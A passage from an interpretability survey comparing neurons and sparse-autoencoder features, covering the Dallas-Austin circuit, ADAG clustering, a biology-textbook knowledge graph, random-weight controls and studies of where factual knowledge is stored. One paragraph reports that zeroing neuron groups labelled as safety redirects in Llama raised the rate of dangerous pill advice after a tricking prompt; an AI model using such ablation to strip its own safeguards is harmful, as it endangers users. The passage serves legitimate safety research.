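Researchers can compare features and neurons on the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which takes two steps to answer. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers it, using a cross-layer transcoder and grouping the features by hand. In their graph, the model first gets from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin.

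Arora and colleagues traced the question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using neurons. They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the total for the five most likely tokens, and removed 12 that are active on everything. This left 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six clusters, which match the categories in the Claude graph. To test a cluster, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4:

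| Cluster | Neurons | Layers | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 | No |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 | Yes |

The changes matched the labels of the five clusters that had an effect. For example, when "Texas" was suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. In most of the 50 similar questions in the dataset, changing the activation of one particular neuron from the "say a capital" cluster was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

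The "state" cluster is the exception, for at least two possible reasons. Other neurons among the 234 that the researchers left out may have the same effect. Or the model may not need the word "state", because Dallas suggests Texas anyway. Steering can't be used to distinguish these explanations, since "Austin" would remain the top prediction under either. If the second is correct, a graph with a "state" node on the main route would be misleading, even though the node is active and has a high score.

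The resemblance between the two graphs makes it more likely that both models take two steps. It is weaker evidence that neurons and features are equally good nodes, because the two studies used different models. Arora and colleagues also knew the six categories before they chose their neurons, and the 23 they chose are only 9% of the circuit. The graphs should resemble each other somewhat anyway if many transcoder features are close copies of neurons, as they are in the open models discussed earlier.

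The descriptions don't always fit the labels either. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is described as "words ending in 'un'". These neurons seem to represent Dallas or Austin only in combination with others, like the three neurons that together picked out the colour red. A reader could not have guessed the clusters from the descriptions alone.

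Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that automatic descriptions of neurons need to improve. They argue that the error terms that come with features are a worse problem. Whether they are worse depends on what the graph is for. A neuron graph has no error terms in the MLP layers, so someone predicting the effect of removing a unit can account for every unit in those layers. A feature graph has clearer nodes, but its error nodes leave gaps. Better labels could make a neuron graph easier to read without changing its nodes, while closing the gaps in a feature graph requires training a better dictionary.

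### Grouping neurons automatically

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, try to replace the hand-sorting. ADAG traces a neuron circuit for each of many prompts, groups the neurons and has language models describe the groups. It doesn't use the passages that activate each neuron most, because these often don't show why the neuron activated. When the researchers traced the activations of random Llama neurons back to the input, the eight preceding tokens explained them well only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depend on text further back.

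ADAG instead gives each neuron two lists of numbers on each prompt. One is the share of its activation that came from each input token, and the other is its contribution to each likely output token. For a pair of neurons, let $a$ be the cosine similarity of their input lists and $b$ that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. Their similarity is

$$S = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

averaged over the prompts where both appear. $S$ is high only if both $a$ and $b$ are. If two neurons both respond to "Dallas", but one raises "Austin" and the other lowers it, then $b$ and $S$ are zero. Without this rule, a group might contain neurons that cancel each other when someone steers it. On the state-capital questions, standard clustering methods with 64 groups put such opposites together in 10% to 23% of the pairs within groups, while ADAG did so in almost none. A person still has to choose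 the number of groups.

To test the descriptions, the researchers had a human expert and a language model describe eight groups from the hand-sorted Dallas circuit. Another model then used each description to predict the two lists. For inputs, the predictions correlated with the true values about equally well, at 0.78 using the expert's descriptions and 0.77 using the model's. For outputs, the model's descriptions did better, at 0.81 against 0.65. But the model's score came from the best of 20 attempts, and the descriptions were scored by a language model, which may favour another model's writing.

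ADAG then processed the state-capital questions without human help. Before any steering, the model's answer to the Dallas question was "Austin", with a probability of 96.5%. Here is what happened when the researchers set some of the groups to zero:

| ADAG's label for the group | Most likely answers without it |
|---|---|
| Capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
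| Not southern capitals | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |
| Oklahoma Tulsa | Austin 96.5%, Texas 1.8% |

The first three results fit the labels, and most other groups had as little effect as the last. But "Austin" kept more than half of its probability without the "Dallas Texas" group, so some of the link between the two cities must run through other units.

That link was weaker still on a question whose answer is Sacramento. Removing the group labelled "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, compared with 93% to 94% when most of the other groups were removed. On a question about Georgia, Llama gave "Georgia" about 63% and "Atlanta" 34% with various minor groups removed. It therefore probably gets this question wrong even with nothing removed, and a graph of that prompt would explain a mistake. Graphs for other states may not have as clear a chain as the graph for the Dallas question.

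The same group can also appear under different names. The group labeled "not southern or western capitals" in the steering results seems to be the one labeled "not Arkansas Wisconsin" in the paper's list of descriptions. The first name suggests a general rule and the second suggests two particular states, so what a reader thinks the model knows would depend on which name the graph displayed.

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that tricks Llama into giving dangerous advice about pills, where no earlier graph could guide the grouping. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. Setting 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised this to 88%, which fits the label, although 21% of the answers were then incoherent. But setting a group labelled "medication safety deflection" to zero stopped the harmful advice completely, and doubling its activations raised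 the rate to 38%, the opposite of what its label implies. Removing a group labelled "unsafe pill advice framing" also made harmful advice more common, at 56%. ADAG found groups of neurons that strongly affect the answer, but the labels for the last two groups gave the wrong direction of effect, and only steering revealed this.

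## A full pipeline: a labelled knowledge graph from a biology textbook

ADAG's graphs cover one question or a few dozen similar ones. Winnicki and colleagues set out to map a whole subject by running a model over *Concepts of Biology*, an introductory textbook. Their pipeline draws links within a layer based on co-activation and links between layers based on weights. A language model then writes relation phrases for these links.

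The nodes are SAE features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. One SAE describes the residual stream at layer 20 and another at layer 21, each with about 65,000 features. A transcoder with about 16,000 features supplies the links between them.

### Choosing the biology features

Most of these features have little to do with biology. To find the ones that do, the researchers also ran the model over a history textbook and a geology textbook, then compared each feature's activity across the books. They looked for three properties:

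- support, meaning that the feature is active often enough in the biology book;
- enrichment, meaning that it is more active there than in the other books;
- localization, meaning that its activity clusters in certain parts of the biology book.

A feature for commas has plenty of support but no enrichment. A feature for the word "organism" might be enriched but appear in every chapter. A feature for lungs would probably do well on all three criteria.

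These scores produce a shortlist of 30,000 features. A language model then reads evidence about when each feature fires and judges whether the feature belongs to the subject. Every later stage uses only the features that pass as nodes.

Filtering features before drawing links affects which links survive, because each node keeps only its strongest neighbours. In a graph of the full dictionary, features for punctuation or stock textbook phrases could take the places of biology features. Filtering cannot add features that are missing from Gemma Scope, but training a new SAE on biology might. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that the features of SAEs trained for the medical domain were more specific and interpretable than Gemma Scope's medical features.

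### From sentences to chapters

The co-occurrence graph starts from sentences. Let $h_{i,v}$ be the activation of feature $v$ at token $i$. The feature's score for sentence $s$ is its highest activation in that sentence, leaving out special tokens:

$$m_{s,v} = \max_{i \in s} h_{i,v}.$$

The feature counts as present if this score exceeds a threshold $\theta_v$, which the researchers set separately for each feature from its scores across the text. A feature that rarely rises above 2 can therefore count as present at 3, even if other features reach 50 in the same sentence. One token that strongly activates the feature is enough, so a passing mention of lungs in a long sentence about exercise would count.

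A feature is present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in at least one sentence there. The researchers then compute the Jaccard similarity of every pair of features at the chosen level.

With larger units, features can be linked even when they appear farther apart in the text. Suppose one feature appears in the book only in the first sentence of a chapter, and another only in the last sentence of the same chapter. Their similarity is 0 when the unit is a sentence and 1 when it is a chapter.

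### Links through a transcoder

Co-occurrence links have no direction. To get directed links, the researchers ask which features at layer 20 would raise which features at layer 21 through the transcoder. Transcoder feature $k$ has a reading vector $r_k$ and a writing vector $w_k$. If $x$ is the residual stream at one token, the feature has activation $t_k = \text{ReLU}(r_k \cdot x)$ and adds $t_k w_k$ to the stream.

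The SAE at layer 20 approximates $x$ as a sum of its active features, $x \approx \sum_a z_a d_a$. Substituting this into the dot product gives

$$r_k \cdot x \approx \sum_a z_a\, A_{ak}, \qquad A_{ak} = d_a \cdot r_k.$$

The source support $A_{ak}$ is therefore how much one unit of SAE feature $a$ raises the input of transcoder feature $k$. At layer 21, SAE feature $b$ reads the stream along its encoder direction $e_b$, so one unit of transcoder feature $k$ raises its input by the target support $G_{bk} = e_b \cdot w_k$. Both are weight edges, and multiplying them gives the strength of the path from $a$ through $k$ to $b$. The static link adds up these paths:

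$$M_{ab} = \sum_k A_{ak}^{+}\, G_{bk}^{+}.$$

The plus signs mean that negative values become zero. This link needs no text, so chance overlap between directions (interference) affects it as it does other weight edges. The link for a particular sentence also depends on what is active:

$$F_{ab} = \sum_{i}\sum_k g_{i,a}\; A_{ak}^{+}\; t_{i,k}\; G_{bk}^{+}\; g_{i,b}.$$

Here $g_{i,a}$ is 1 if SAE feature $a$ is active at token $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $g_{i,b}$ does the same for feature $b$.

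Suppose a "lungs" feature at layer 20 is active at strength 4, a "gas exchange" feature at layer 21 is active on the same token, and two transcoder features connect them:

| | Transcoder feature 1 | Transcoder feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source support $A$ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Target support $G$ | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Activation $t$, if only "lungs" contributes | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Added to the static link | 0.20 | 0 |
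| Added to the sentence link | 0.40 | 0 |
| Effect on the input of "gas exchange" | +0.80 | −0.96 |

The graph shows a link of 0.40 from "lungs" to "gas exchange". But the two paths together change the input of "gas exchange" by 0.80 − 0.96 = −0.16, so "lungs" slightly suppresses it. The graph gets the sign wrong because it discards the path through transcoder feature 2.

The sentence link also counts all of a transcoder feature's activity, whatever caused it. Suppose a "blood" feature also fires and raises the activation of transcoder feature 1 from 2 to 10. "Lungs" still contributes only 0.80 along this path, but its link grows from 0.40 to 2.0. The link depends on whether "lungs" is on, but not on how strongly it is active. An attribution edge would use that strength and keep the negative path.

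Winnicki and colleagues describe the support scores as linear approximations that don't fully account for the model's computation. They present the graph as a middle ground between correlation and a literal claim about the model's causal structure, and name attribution-based links as their most important next step.

The links also omit attention. The researchers describe the transcoder as a map from one residual stream to another, but per-layer transcoders imitate only the MLP layer, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) makes clear. An attention layer between the streams after layers 20 and 21 also adds information from earlier tokens, and no link represents this. A link also requires both SAE features to be active on the same token, so a sentence that mentions lungs at the beginning and gas exchange at the end might produce no link between them.

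SAE features may not be the best choice for the visible nodes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares SAEs and transcoders on a model whose MLP layer has a known set of 8,192 output directions. Transcoders did better on every measure in every configuration. The test may favour transcoders, because the model's MLP layer keeps only its most active units, much as a TopK transcoder does. However, the paper reports that the advantage doesn't depend on whether the transcoder can represent the layer exactly.

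### Grouping nodes and naming links

A sentence can activate thousands of features, so the researchers also arrange the features in a hierarchy. They find neighbourhoods by linking features that are among each other's nearest neighbours, then repeatedly merge these neighbourhoods into broader groups. A summarising step names each group with a concept more general than any of its members. A user can then build a graph from only the features in a few selected groups.

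In a sentence graph, a group can collapse into a single supernode. For each directed link, the method finds the smallest group that contains both ends, then keeps that group and every larger group containing it from collapsing. Any other group with at least two active features may collapse, up to a level in the hierarchy that the researchers choose.

Suppose "respiratory system" contains two smaller groups, "airways" and "gas exchange". If the only links run from features in "airways" to features in "gas exchange", the smallest group containing both ends of each link is "respiratory system", so it must stay open. The two smaller groups can collapse, and the graph shows one arrow between them. If there is also a link from "trachea" to "bronchi", both in "airways", then "airways" must stay open too.

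A supernode formed this way can't hide a link between its own members, as a hand-made one can. But any stored link, however weak, prevents a group from collapsing, so the densest graphs, which most need simplifying, may be the hardest to compress.

The last stage names the links. For a co-occurrence link, the labelling model receives some sentences in which both features are present and others in which only one is. It first checks that the shared sentences support both concepts, then proposes a short phrase. A validation step rejects phrases that are generic, get the link's direction wrong or only repeat the feature descriptions. If the evidence is weak, the pipeline uses a more cautious phrase.

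For example, one link connects features described as "yellow" and "national parks". The sentences in which both features were present were mostly about Yellowstone. Comparing them with sentences in which only one feature was present shows that the link concerns a place name, whereas the descriptions alone would have suggested a colour.

For a directed link, the pipeline selects the sentences in which the path through the transcoder scored highest. The labelling model also receives a description of the strongest transcoder feature as a hint. It must write a phrase that describes a step from the source to the target.

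However, the labelling model can take the relation from the sentences or from biology it learned in training. If a sentence explains that oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood, the model can write "supply oxygen to" on an arrow from "lungs" to "blood" without any information about Gemma. A simple test would be to give it the same sentences with randomly chosen pairs of features that also fire on them. If it writes equally convincing labels for those pairs, its labels are not evidence about Gemma's links. Winnicki and colleagues show examples of labels but report no accuracy score for them.

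### Recovering the chapters

The main evidence for the graph is that it reflects the organisation of the book. The researchers drew the sentence graph once, then coloured the same layout by how active each feature was in each chapter. Inheritance, biotechnology, the endocrine system and the respiratory system each activated features in a different region. Activity for four subchapters on the respiratory system overlapped within one region but peaked at different points.

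They also measured how well the links matched the chapters when they built the graph from units of different sizes:

| Measure | Sentences | Paragraphs | Subchapters | Chapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter match | 2.005 | 2.190 | 1.109 | 0.995 |
| Subchapter match | 0.849 | 0.836 | 0.226 | 0.247 |
| Link weight within a chapter | 0.870 | 0.811 | 0.575 | 0.230 |
| Distance ratio | 0.828 | 0.781 | 0.849 | 0.983 |

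The match scores use mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's group in the graph reduces uncertainty about the chapter or subchapter where the feature is most prominent. Their scaling allows values above 1, so 2.190 doesn't mean a perfect match. The third row gives the share of total link weight on links between features with the same main chapter. The distance ratio is the average distance between features from the same chapter divided by the average distance between features from different chapters, so lower is better.

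Graphs built from sentences and paragraphs group features by chapter much better than those built from larger units. In the sentence graph, 87% of the link weight stays within a chapter. If the book had 20 chapters with equal numbers of features, random links would give about 5%. The difference in distance is smaller. Even in the paragraph graph, features from the same chapter are only 22% closer together than features from different chapters.

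Winnicki and colleagues argue that recovering the chapters is a real test because nothing in the construction optimises the graph for it, and because biology chapters share much of their vocabulary. But the filter had already chosen features by how localized they were. Suppose two features each appear in 100 sentences, with 90 of one feature's sentences in chapter 7 and 90 of the other's in chapter 12. They can share at most 20 sentences, ten in each chapter, so their Jaccard similarity can't exceed 20/180, or about 0.11. Two equally localized features from the same chapter could have a similarity of 1. Strong links will therefore tend to stay within chapters even if the model has no particular way of organising biology.

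The result still has some value, because the filter can't create subchapter structure just by favouring features from one chapter. But 5% is the wrong baseline. Rebuilding the graph without the localization criterion would give a fairer estimate of how much structure comes from the links.

### The book's contents and the model's knowledge

The paper's abstract calls the result a "global map of model knowledge", but the graph covers a single subject and can include only concepts that this textbook activates. Its directed part covers one pair of neighbouring layers. The abstract also mentions auditing whether a model's reasoning is faithful, while the discussion presents the graph only as a prerequisite for comparing internal concepts with a model's written reasoning. The researchers haven't made that comparison.

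The larger problem is that the researchers record the model's features while it reads the book, and no stage of the pipeline tests it with questions. If a sentence explains how the lungs exchange gases, the features for lungs and gas exchange may both fire because the words are there, even if the model never learned the connection and would fail a question about it.

An altered textbook could help separate the two. Someone could rewrite the respiratory chapter so that the kidneys exchange gases, then rebuild the co-occurrence graph. If "kidneys" replaced "lungs" as the main neighbour of "gas exchange", the graph would reflect the text. A second, unaltered biology textbook would be less informative because it would contain the same facts.

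Winnicki and colleagues report no ablation or steering, and no graph built from neurons or plain words. The word graph is the most obvious omission for the chapter result. "Trachea", "bronchi" and "lungs" appear in the same sentences, so linking words by co-occurrence should recover much of the book's structure without a language model. The features would have to do better than a word graph to justify the extra machinery.

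Such a comparison is feasible, and the features could do better. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues compared SAE features with a bag of words, which represents a text only by the words it contains. The features did better on safety-related classification tasks, scoring above 0.8 out of 1. This is a reason to run the comparison on the textbook, though classifying texts is a different task from recovering relations between concepts.

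### Graphs of models that know nothing

A stricter control is to repeat the whole procedure on a model with random weights. Any structure that still appears can't come from what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to the readability of SAE features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

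They randomised the models in several ways. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. In a third, they used the models' weights from before training. They trained SAEs on each version, had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped.

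The likely reason is that a random network still receives the same embedding each time a word appears, so an SAE can learn an easily described feature for that word. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell to roughly chance. They also used toy models to explore whether random layers merely preserve the sparse structure of text or strengthen it, and found some evidence for both.

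In a random model, a feature for "lung" and another for "oxygen" would fire in many of the same sentences. They could pass the textbook filter, join the respiratory region and help the graph recover the chapters. The labelling model could describe the link between them in a true sentence about biology, even though the random model has learned no biology. Nobody appears to have tested how good such a graph would be, so we can't tell from the published chapter scores how much of the structure depends on what Gemma learned.

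Shuffling the activations, the control in *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs*, wouldn't solve this. The links in a random model's graph would come from words occurring together in the text, not from chance, so they would remain after comparison with shuffled activations and would probably appear in repeated samples too.

Heap and colleagues did find signs that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones. The gap in readability was clearer for small models, and they note that Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in one-layer models. Features in later layers of the trained models also responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few. This suggests checking whether the textbook graph's "breathing" node also fires on a sentence such as "She couldn't get enough air", which conveys the concept without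 its usual vocabulary.

Other measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares SAEs trained with the same recipe on the small model SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialised copy. It measures how unevenly a dictionary's directions share the available space. The trained model's dictionaries were more uneven in all ten layers tested, while the random copy's stayed close to the minimum. The comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't show that any particular feature is meaningful.

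### Random dictionaries

Randomising weights in the SAE instead tests whether the nodes depend on what the SAE learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with the encoder or decoder directions fixed at random values, or with the decoder directions kept close to random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On causal editing, which tests whether changing features produces a specific change in the model, the baselines scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

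The baselines are not entirely random, though. The version that kept decoder directions close to their random starting points required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between each direction and its start. A direction at this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start, so training can move it considerably towards a real concept.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common. A textbook graph could miss specialised concepts for the same reason, since specialised terms are rare in the general text used to train public SAEs.

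Learned features clearly outperform random ones on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses learned features to match corresponding items in sources such as knowledge graphs and formal mathematics. When a random encoder of the same width and sparsity replaced the SAE encoder, the results were worse than with the model's plain activations in all 16 comparisons. This control is harsher than a frozen encoder because no later training can compensate for the random directions.

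Random dictionaries might affect the two parts of the textbook graph differently. The co-occurrence graph depends only on when features fire, so another dictionary with similar firing patterns would give similar links. The directed links also depend on the decoder directions at layer 20 and the encoder directions at layer 21, so two dictionaries with equally readable features could produce different directed links.

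### Controls for the links

The closest test of links like these comes from Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, whose team overlaps with that of Heap and colleagues. They trained one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, then computed the Jacobian between the two sets of features, which gives each output feature's response to each input feature. If a transcoder reproduced the layer's response exactly, the entry for features $a$ and $b$ would be

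$$J_{ba} = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} G_{bk}\, A_{ak}.$$

This is the static textbook link with its negative values restored and inactive transcoder features removed. In the "lungs" example, $J_{ba}$ is 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04, which gives the correct total of −0.16 when "lungs" has a strength of 4. Farnik and colleagues compute the responses through the MLP layer itself, so the links don't depend on how well a transcoder approximates it.

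The training loss penalised the absolute size of the Jacobian's entries, so that each output feature would depend on only a few input features. The full Jacobians for a batch of text could have about a trillion entries. But only $k$ input features and $k$ output features are active at any token, so the computation needs $k \times k$ entries per token. Training a pair of SAEs this way took about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE. In Pythia 410M, the links between features were much sparser than those between ordinary SAEs, and reconstruction was only slightly worse.

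When Farnik and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomised models, the links were much less sparse than in the trained ones. This is better evidence of learned structure than readable nodes are, because the links themselves differ. They call the finding preliminary, and it doesn't show that a particular link represents a fact. It also required SAEs trained with the extra penalty. The textbook graph uses ordinary SAEs, so its directed links may be dense for reasons that have little to do with biology.

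Intervening on the model would test specific links. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, by Deng, Hu and colleagues, grouped SAE features that were active together on a handful of prompts, with separate groups for concepts such as countries and relations such as "capital city". Ablating a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways. Amplifying a group made the model's answer fit that group's concept or relation instead of the one in the prompt, and amplifying one group of each kind combined the two changes.

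A researcher could test the textbook graph in the same way, by silencing the "lungs" feature at layer 20 and checking whether the activation of "gas exchange" at layer 21 falls by about as much as the link predicts. The researcher could then repeat the test on pairs that the graph leaves unlinked. To find out whether the model uses the connection as knowledge, the researcher would also have to ask it a question whose prompt doesn't contain the answer.

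## What features and neurons reveal about stored facts

A prompt such as "The capital of France is" doesn't contain its answer, so the model has to supply the answer from its weights. Researchers have used such prompts to look for three things inside a model:

- a concept, meaning units that respond to France;
- a fact, meaning units that determine France's capital but not its language or continent;
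- a way to change a fact, so that the model gives a new answer to every wording of the question and still answers other questions correctly.

There is better evidence that features represent concepts than that neurons do. For facts, the strongest evidence comes from groups of features that represent a country or a relation, though the Dallas circuit provides similar evidence for neurons on a smaller scale. Editing the weights has had some success with both features and neurons, but no comparison has yet shown which is better.

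### Removing units and measuring the answer

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared features and neurons on factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The prompts came from ParaRel, a dataset that words facts from 38 relations in several ways. One asks for the official language of the Republic of Ingushetia, which is Russian. Some give the answer away, such as one that asks who makes the Fiat Grande Punto. The main measure was the share of the correct answer's probability that disappeared when the researchers removed a set of units:

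$$\Delta\text{Prob} = \frac{P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}.$$

If the probability of "Russian" falls from 0.80 to 0.20, the drop is 0.75.

For each prompt, they removed every feature whose activation was more than 30% of the highest feature activation anywhere in the model. They scored interpretability using the method of Bills and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini described each unit from the three facts that activated it most, then predicted the unit's activations on six other facts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

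| Units removed | Drop, 2B | Drop, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer: SAE features | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| MLP layer: independent components | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| MLP layer: principal components | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| MLP layer: random directions | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| MLP layer: neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
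| Residual stream after attention: SAE features | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Residual stream after the MLP layer: SAE features | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The fairest comparison is between neurons and the SAE features of the MLP layer, because both describe the same activations. On the smaller model, features produced a drop of 0.73 and neurons a drop of 0.45. On the larger model, the drops were 0.78 and 0.43. Some of these features may be near copies of neurons, as many transcoder features are, and the comparison doesn't separate those features from the rest.

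The residual-stream features had the largest effect, but they are weaker evidence of where a fact is stored, because removing "Russian" from the stream would lower its probability no matter where the model had stored the fact.

The gap in interpretability is wider than the gap in effect. It remains when the researchers rank units by activation and score them one at a time. The most active neurons stay below 0.4, while the most active features reach about 0.7. This agrees with the earlier readability tests on ordinary text. But a feature that fires on any sentence about languages would score well here, so the result shows that GPT-4o-mini can identify which subjects activate a feature. It doesn't show whether the feature contains a particular fact.

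### What the drops include

Chen and colleagues remove a neuron by setting it to zero and leaving the rest of its layer unchanged. To remove a feature, they encode the layer's activations with the SAE, set the feature to zero, decode the result and substitute it for the original activations. This also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the measured drop includes both losses.

Neither the main text nor the appendices describe the obvious control, which is to swap in a reconstruction with every feature kept. The paper's chart of gradual removal starts at zero units removed, but it is unclear from the text whether that point uses the reconstruction or the original activations.

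Reconstructing a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can destroy a lot of knowledge, even when no features are removed. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested this as a control by reconstructing the residual stream at a single layer, using cities whose country and continent the model knew. At layer 1, the best of four public SAEs preserved 95% of the model's answers, another preserved about half, and the worst preserved almost none.

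Small losses could also build up over many layers. If an SAE in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers preserved 95% of the answer's probability, and the losses multiplied, $0.95^{26} \approx 0.26$ of the probability would remain. That is a drop of 0.74 before anyone removes a feature, about the same as the 0.73 that Chen and colleagues report. They don't say how many layers they replace at once, and Gemma's SAEs may be more accurate than this, so the calculation only shows how large the problem could be.

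The random directions can't serve as the missing control. A full set of perpendicular directions reconstructs any vector exactly, so their drop of 0.05 would include no reconstruction error. The paper's description of this baseline also can't be quite right. It lists four times as many perpendicular random directions as the layer has neurons, and the same number of independent components, but neither method can produce more directions than there are neurons.

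Chen and colleagues also selected neurons and features for the test in different ways. They chose neurons for their estimated effect on the answer, using integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons, but chose features only for being strongly active. This should favour neurons, which makes the features' larger effect more impressive. However, the gradients measured each neuron's effect relative to its activation on a string of end-of-text markers, while the removal test set the neuron to zero, so the neurons with the highest scores needn't be the ones whose removal matters most.

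The number of units removed also varies, since a single fact can activate 20 or more neurons but usually activates fewer features. The gradual test avoids this by removing equal numbers of features and neurons. Removing one feature from the residual stream after the MLP layer cut the answer's probability by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing one neuron. The 60% figure still includes any reconstruction error.

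It is unclear which SAEs produced the results. The paper names Gemma Scope's pretrained ones, but an appendix lists settings for training SAEs from scratch, including a sigmoid activation that Gemma Scope doesn't use. Another appendix describes decoding the features with the encoder's directions, although Gemma Scope has a separate decoder. In the earlier example with two neurons and three concepts, reusing the encoder's directions made the reconstruction twice as large as the input. If the code follows the appendix, this kind of reconstruction error could cause much of the drop.

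Chen and colleagues also conclude that the size of the dictionary matters little. As evidence, they report that the active features in dictionaries of different sizes lie at corresponding positions, with an overlap of 88% to 94%. Feature 100 in one dictionary, for example, would correspond to features 800 to 807 in a dictionary eight times as large. But SAE training normally numbers features arbitrarily, so their positions should not correspond. Without an explanation, the overlap is a poor reason to expect the same results from a dictionary of another size.

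### Responding to a subject

In another test, Chen and colleagues checked whether features and neurons respond only to relevant facts. They identified the features and neurons associated with five relations, including official languages and record labels. They then gave the model sets of 2,591 facts, raising the share that came from those relations from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. The features' activations rose with the share and formed clearly separate distributions. The neurons were active even at 0%, and their distributions overlapped.

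The effect sizes in the appendix are more favourable to neurons. Each is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and anything above 0.8 counts as large. Between 0% and 100%, the effect was 11.4 for features and 6.9 for neurons on the 2B model, and 12.2 and 5.0 on the 9B model, so neurons also distinguished the extremes easily. Between 0% and 20%, neurons did better than features, with an effect of 2.3 against 1.3 on the 2B model and 2.5 against 0.6 on the 9B model.

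On the 2B model, the neurons' average fell slightly when the share of relevant facts rose from 60% to 80%, which is hard to explain. For any fixed set of units, the average should rise by roughly equal amounts as that share rises in equal steps. For example, if the units average 10 on relevant facts and 2 on others, their overall average is 6.8 when 60% of the facts are relevant and 8.4 when 80% are. Uneven sampling or a change in which neurons the researchers recorded might explain the drop, but the paper discusses neither.

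Even a perfect score on this test would only be evidence that a unit represents a concept. A unit that fires on every sentence about record labels would pass even if it contained no information about which musician recorded for which label.

### Separating a city's country from its continent

Removing a "Paris" feature should lower the probability of "France", but it would probably lower the probabilities of "Europe" and "French" too. To find where a model stores a single fact, a researcher has to change one of these answers without changing the others.

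Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether units in GPT-2 Small represent a city's country separately from its continent, using 40 cities from RAVEL, a benchmark for separating related facts. They ran the model on two cities, such as Toronto and Tokyo, and copied the activations of some units from the Tokyo run into the Toronto run. If those units represent only the country, the model should now place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. A training procedure chose which units to copy, and the final score is the average of the accuracies for country and continent.

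They compared SAE features with what they call neurons, which are coordinates of the residual stream and not hidden units of an MLP layer. For an upper reference point, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions from examples of the desired change. These are the results at layer 1 for changing the country and preserving the continent:

| Units | Country correct | Continent correct | Average | Share of units copied |
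|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinates | 96% | 46% | 71% | 89% |
| OpenAI's SAE | 95% | 51% | 73% | 1.5% |
| Bloom's SAE | 49% | 36% | 43% | 0.9% |
| DAS directions | 94% | 93% | 94% | 76% |

OpenAI's SAE roughly matched the coordinates, and the other three SAEs did worse. At layer 5, OpenAI's SAE scored 70% and the coordinates 73%.

Only DAS clearly separated the two facts. An average of 71% to 73% may not reflect any separation. If the two cities share a continent in about half of the pairs, copying every coordinate would change almost every country and leave the continent correct about half the time, for an average near 75%. The procedure came close to this, copying 89% of the coordinates. On the reverse task of changing the continent and preserving the country, it copied only 12%. It preserved 97% of the countries and got 48% of the continents right, as copying almost nothing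 would. Chaudhary and Geiger plot a copy-nothing baseline but don't list it in their tables.

A larger comparison avoids this ambiguity. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look inside models, used cities' continents, countries and languages. Half of their questions asked about the attribute they were changing and half about a different one, so copying everything or nothing should score only about 50%. They used the public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average accuracy across layers:

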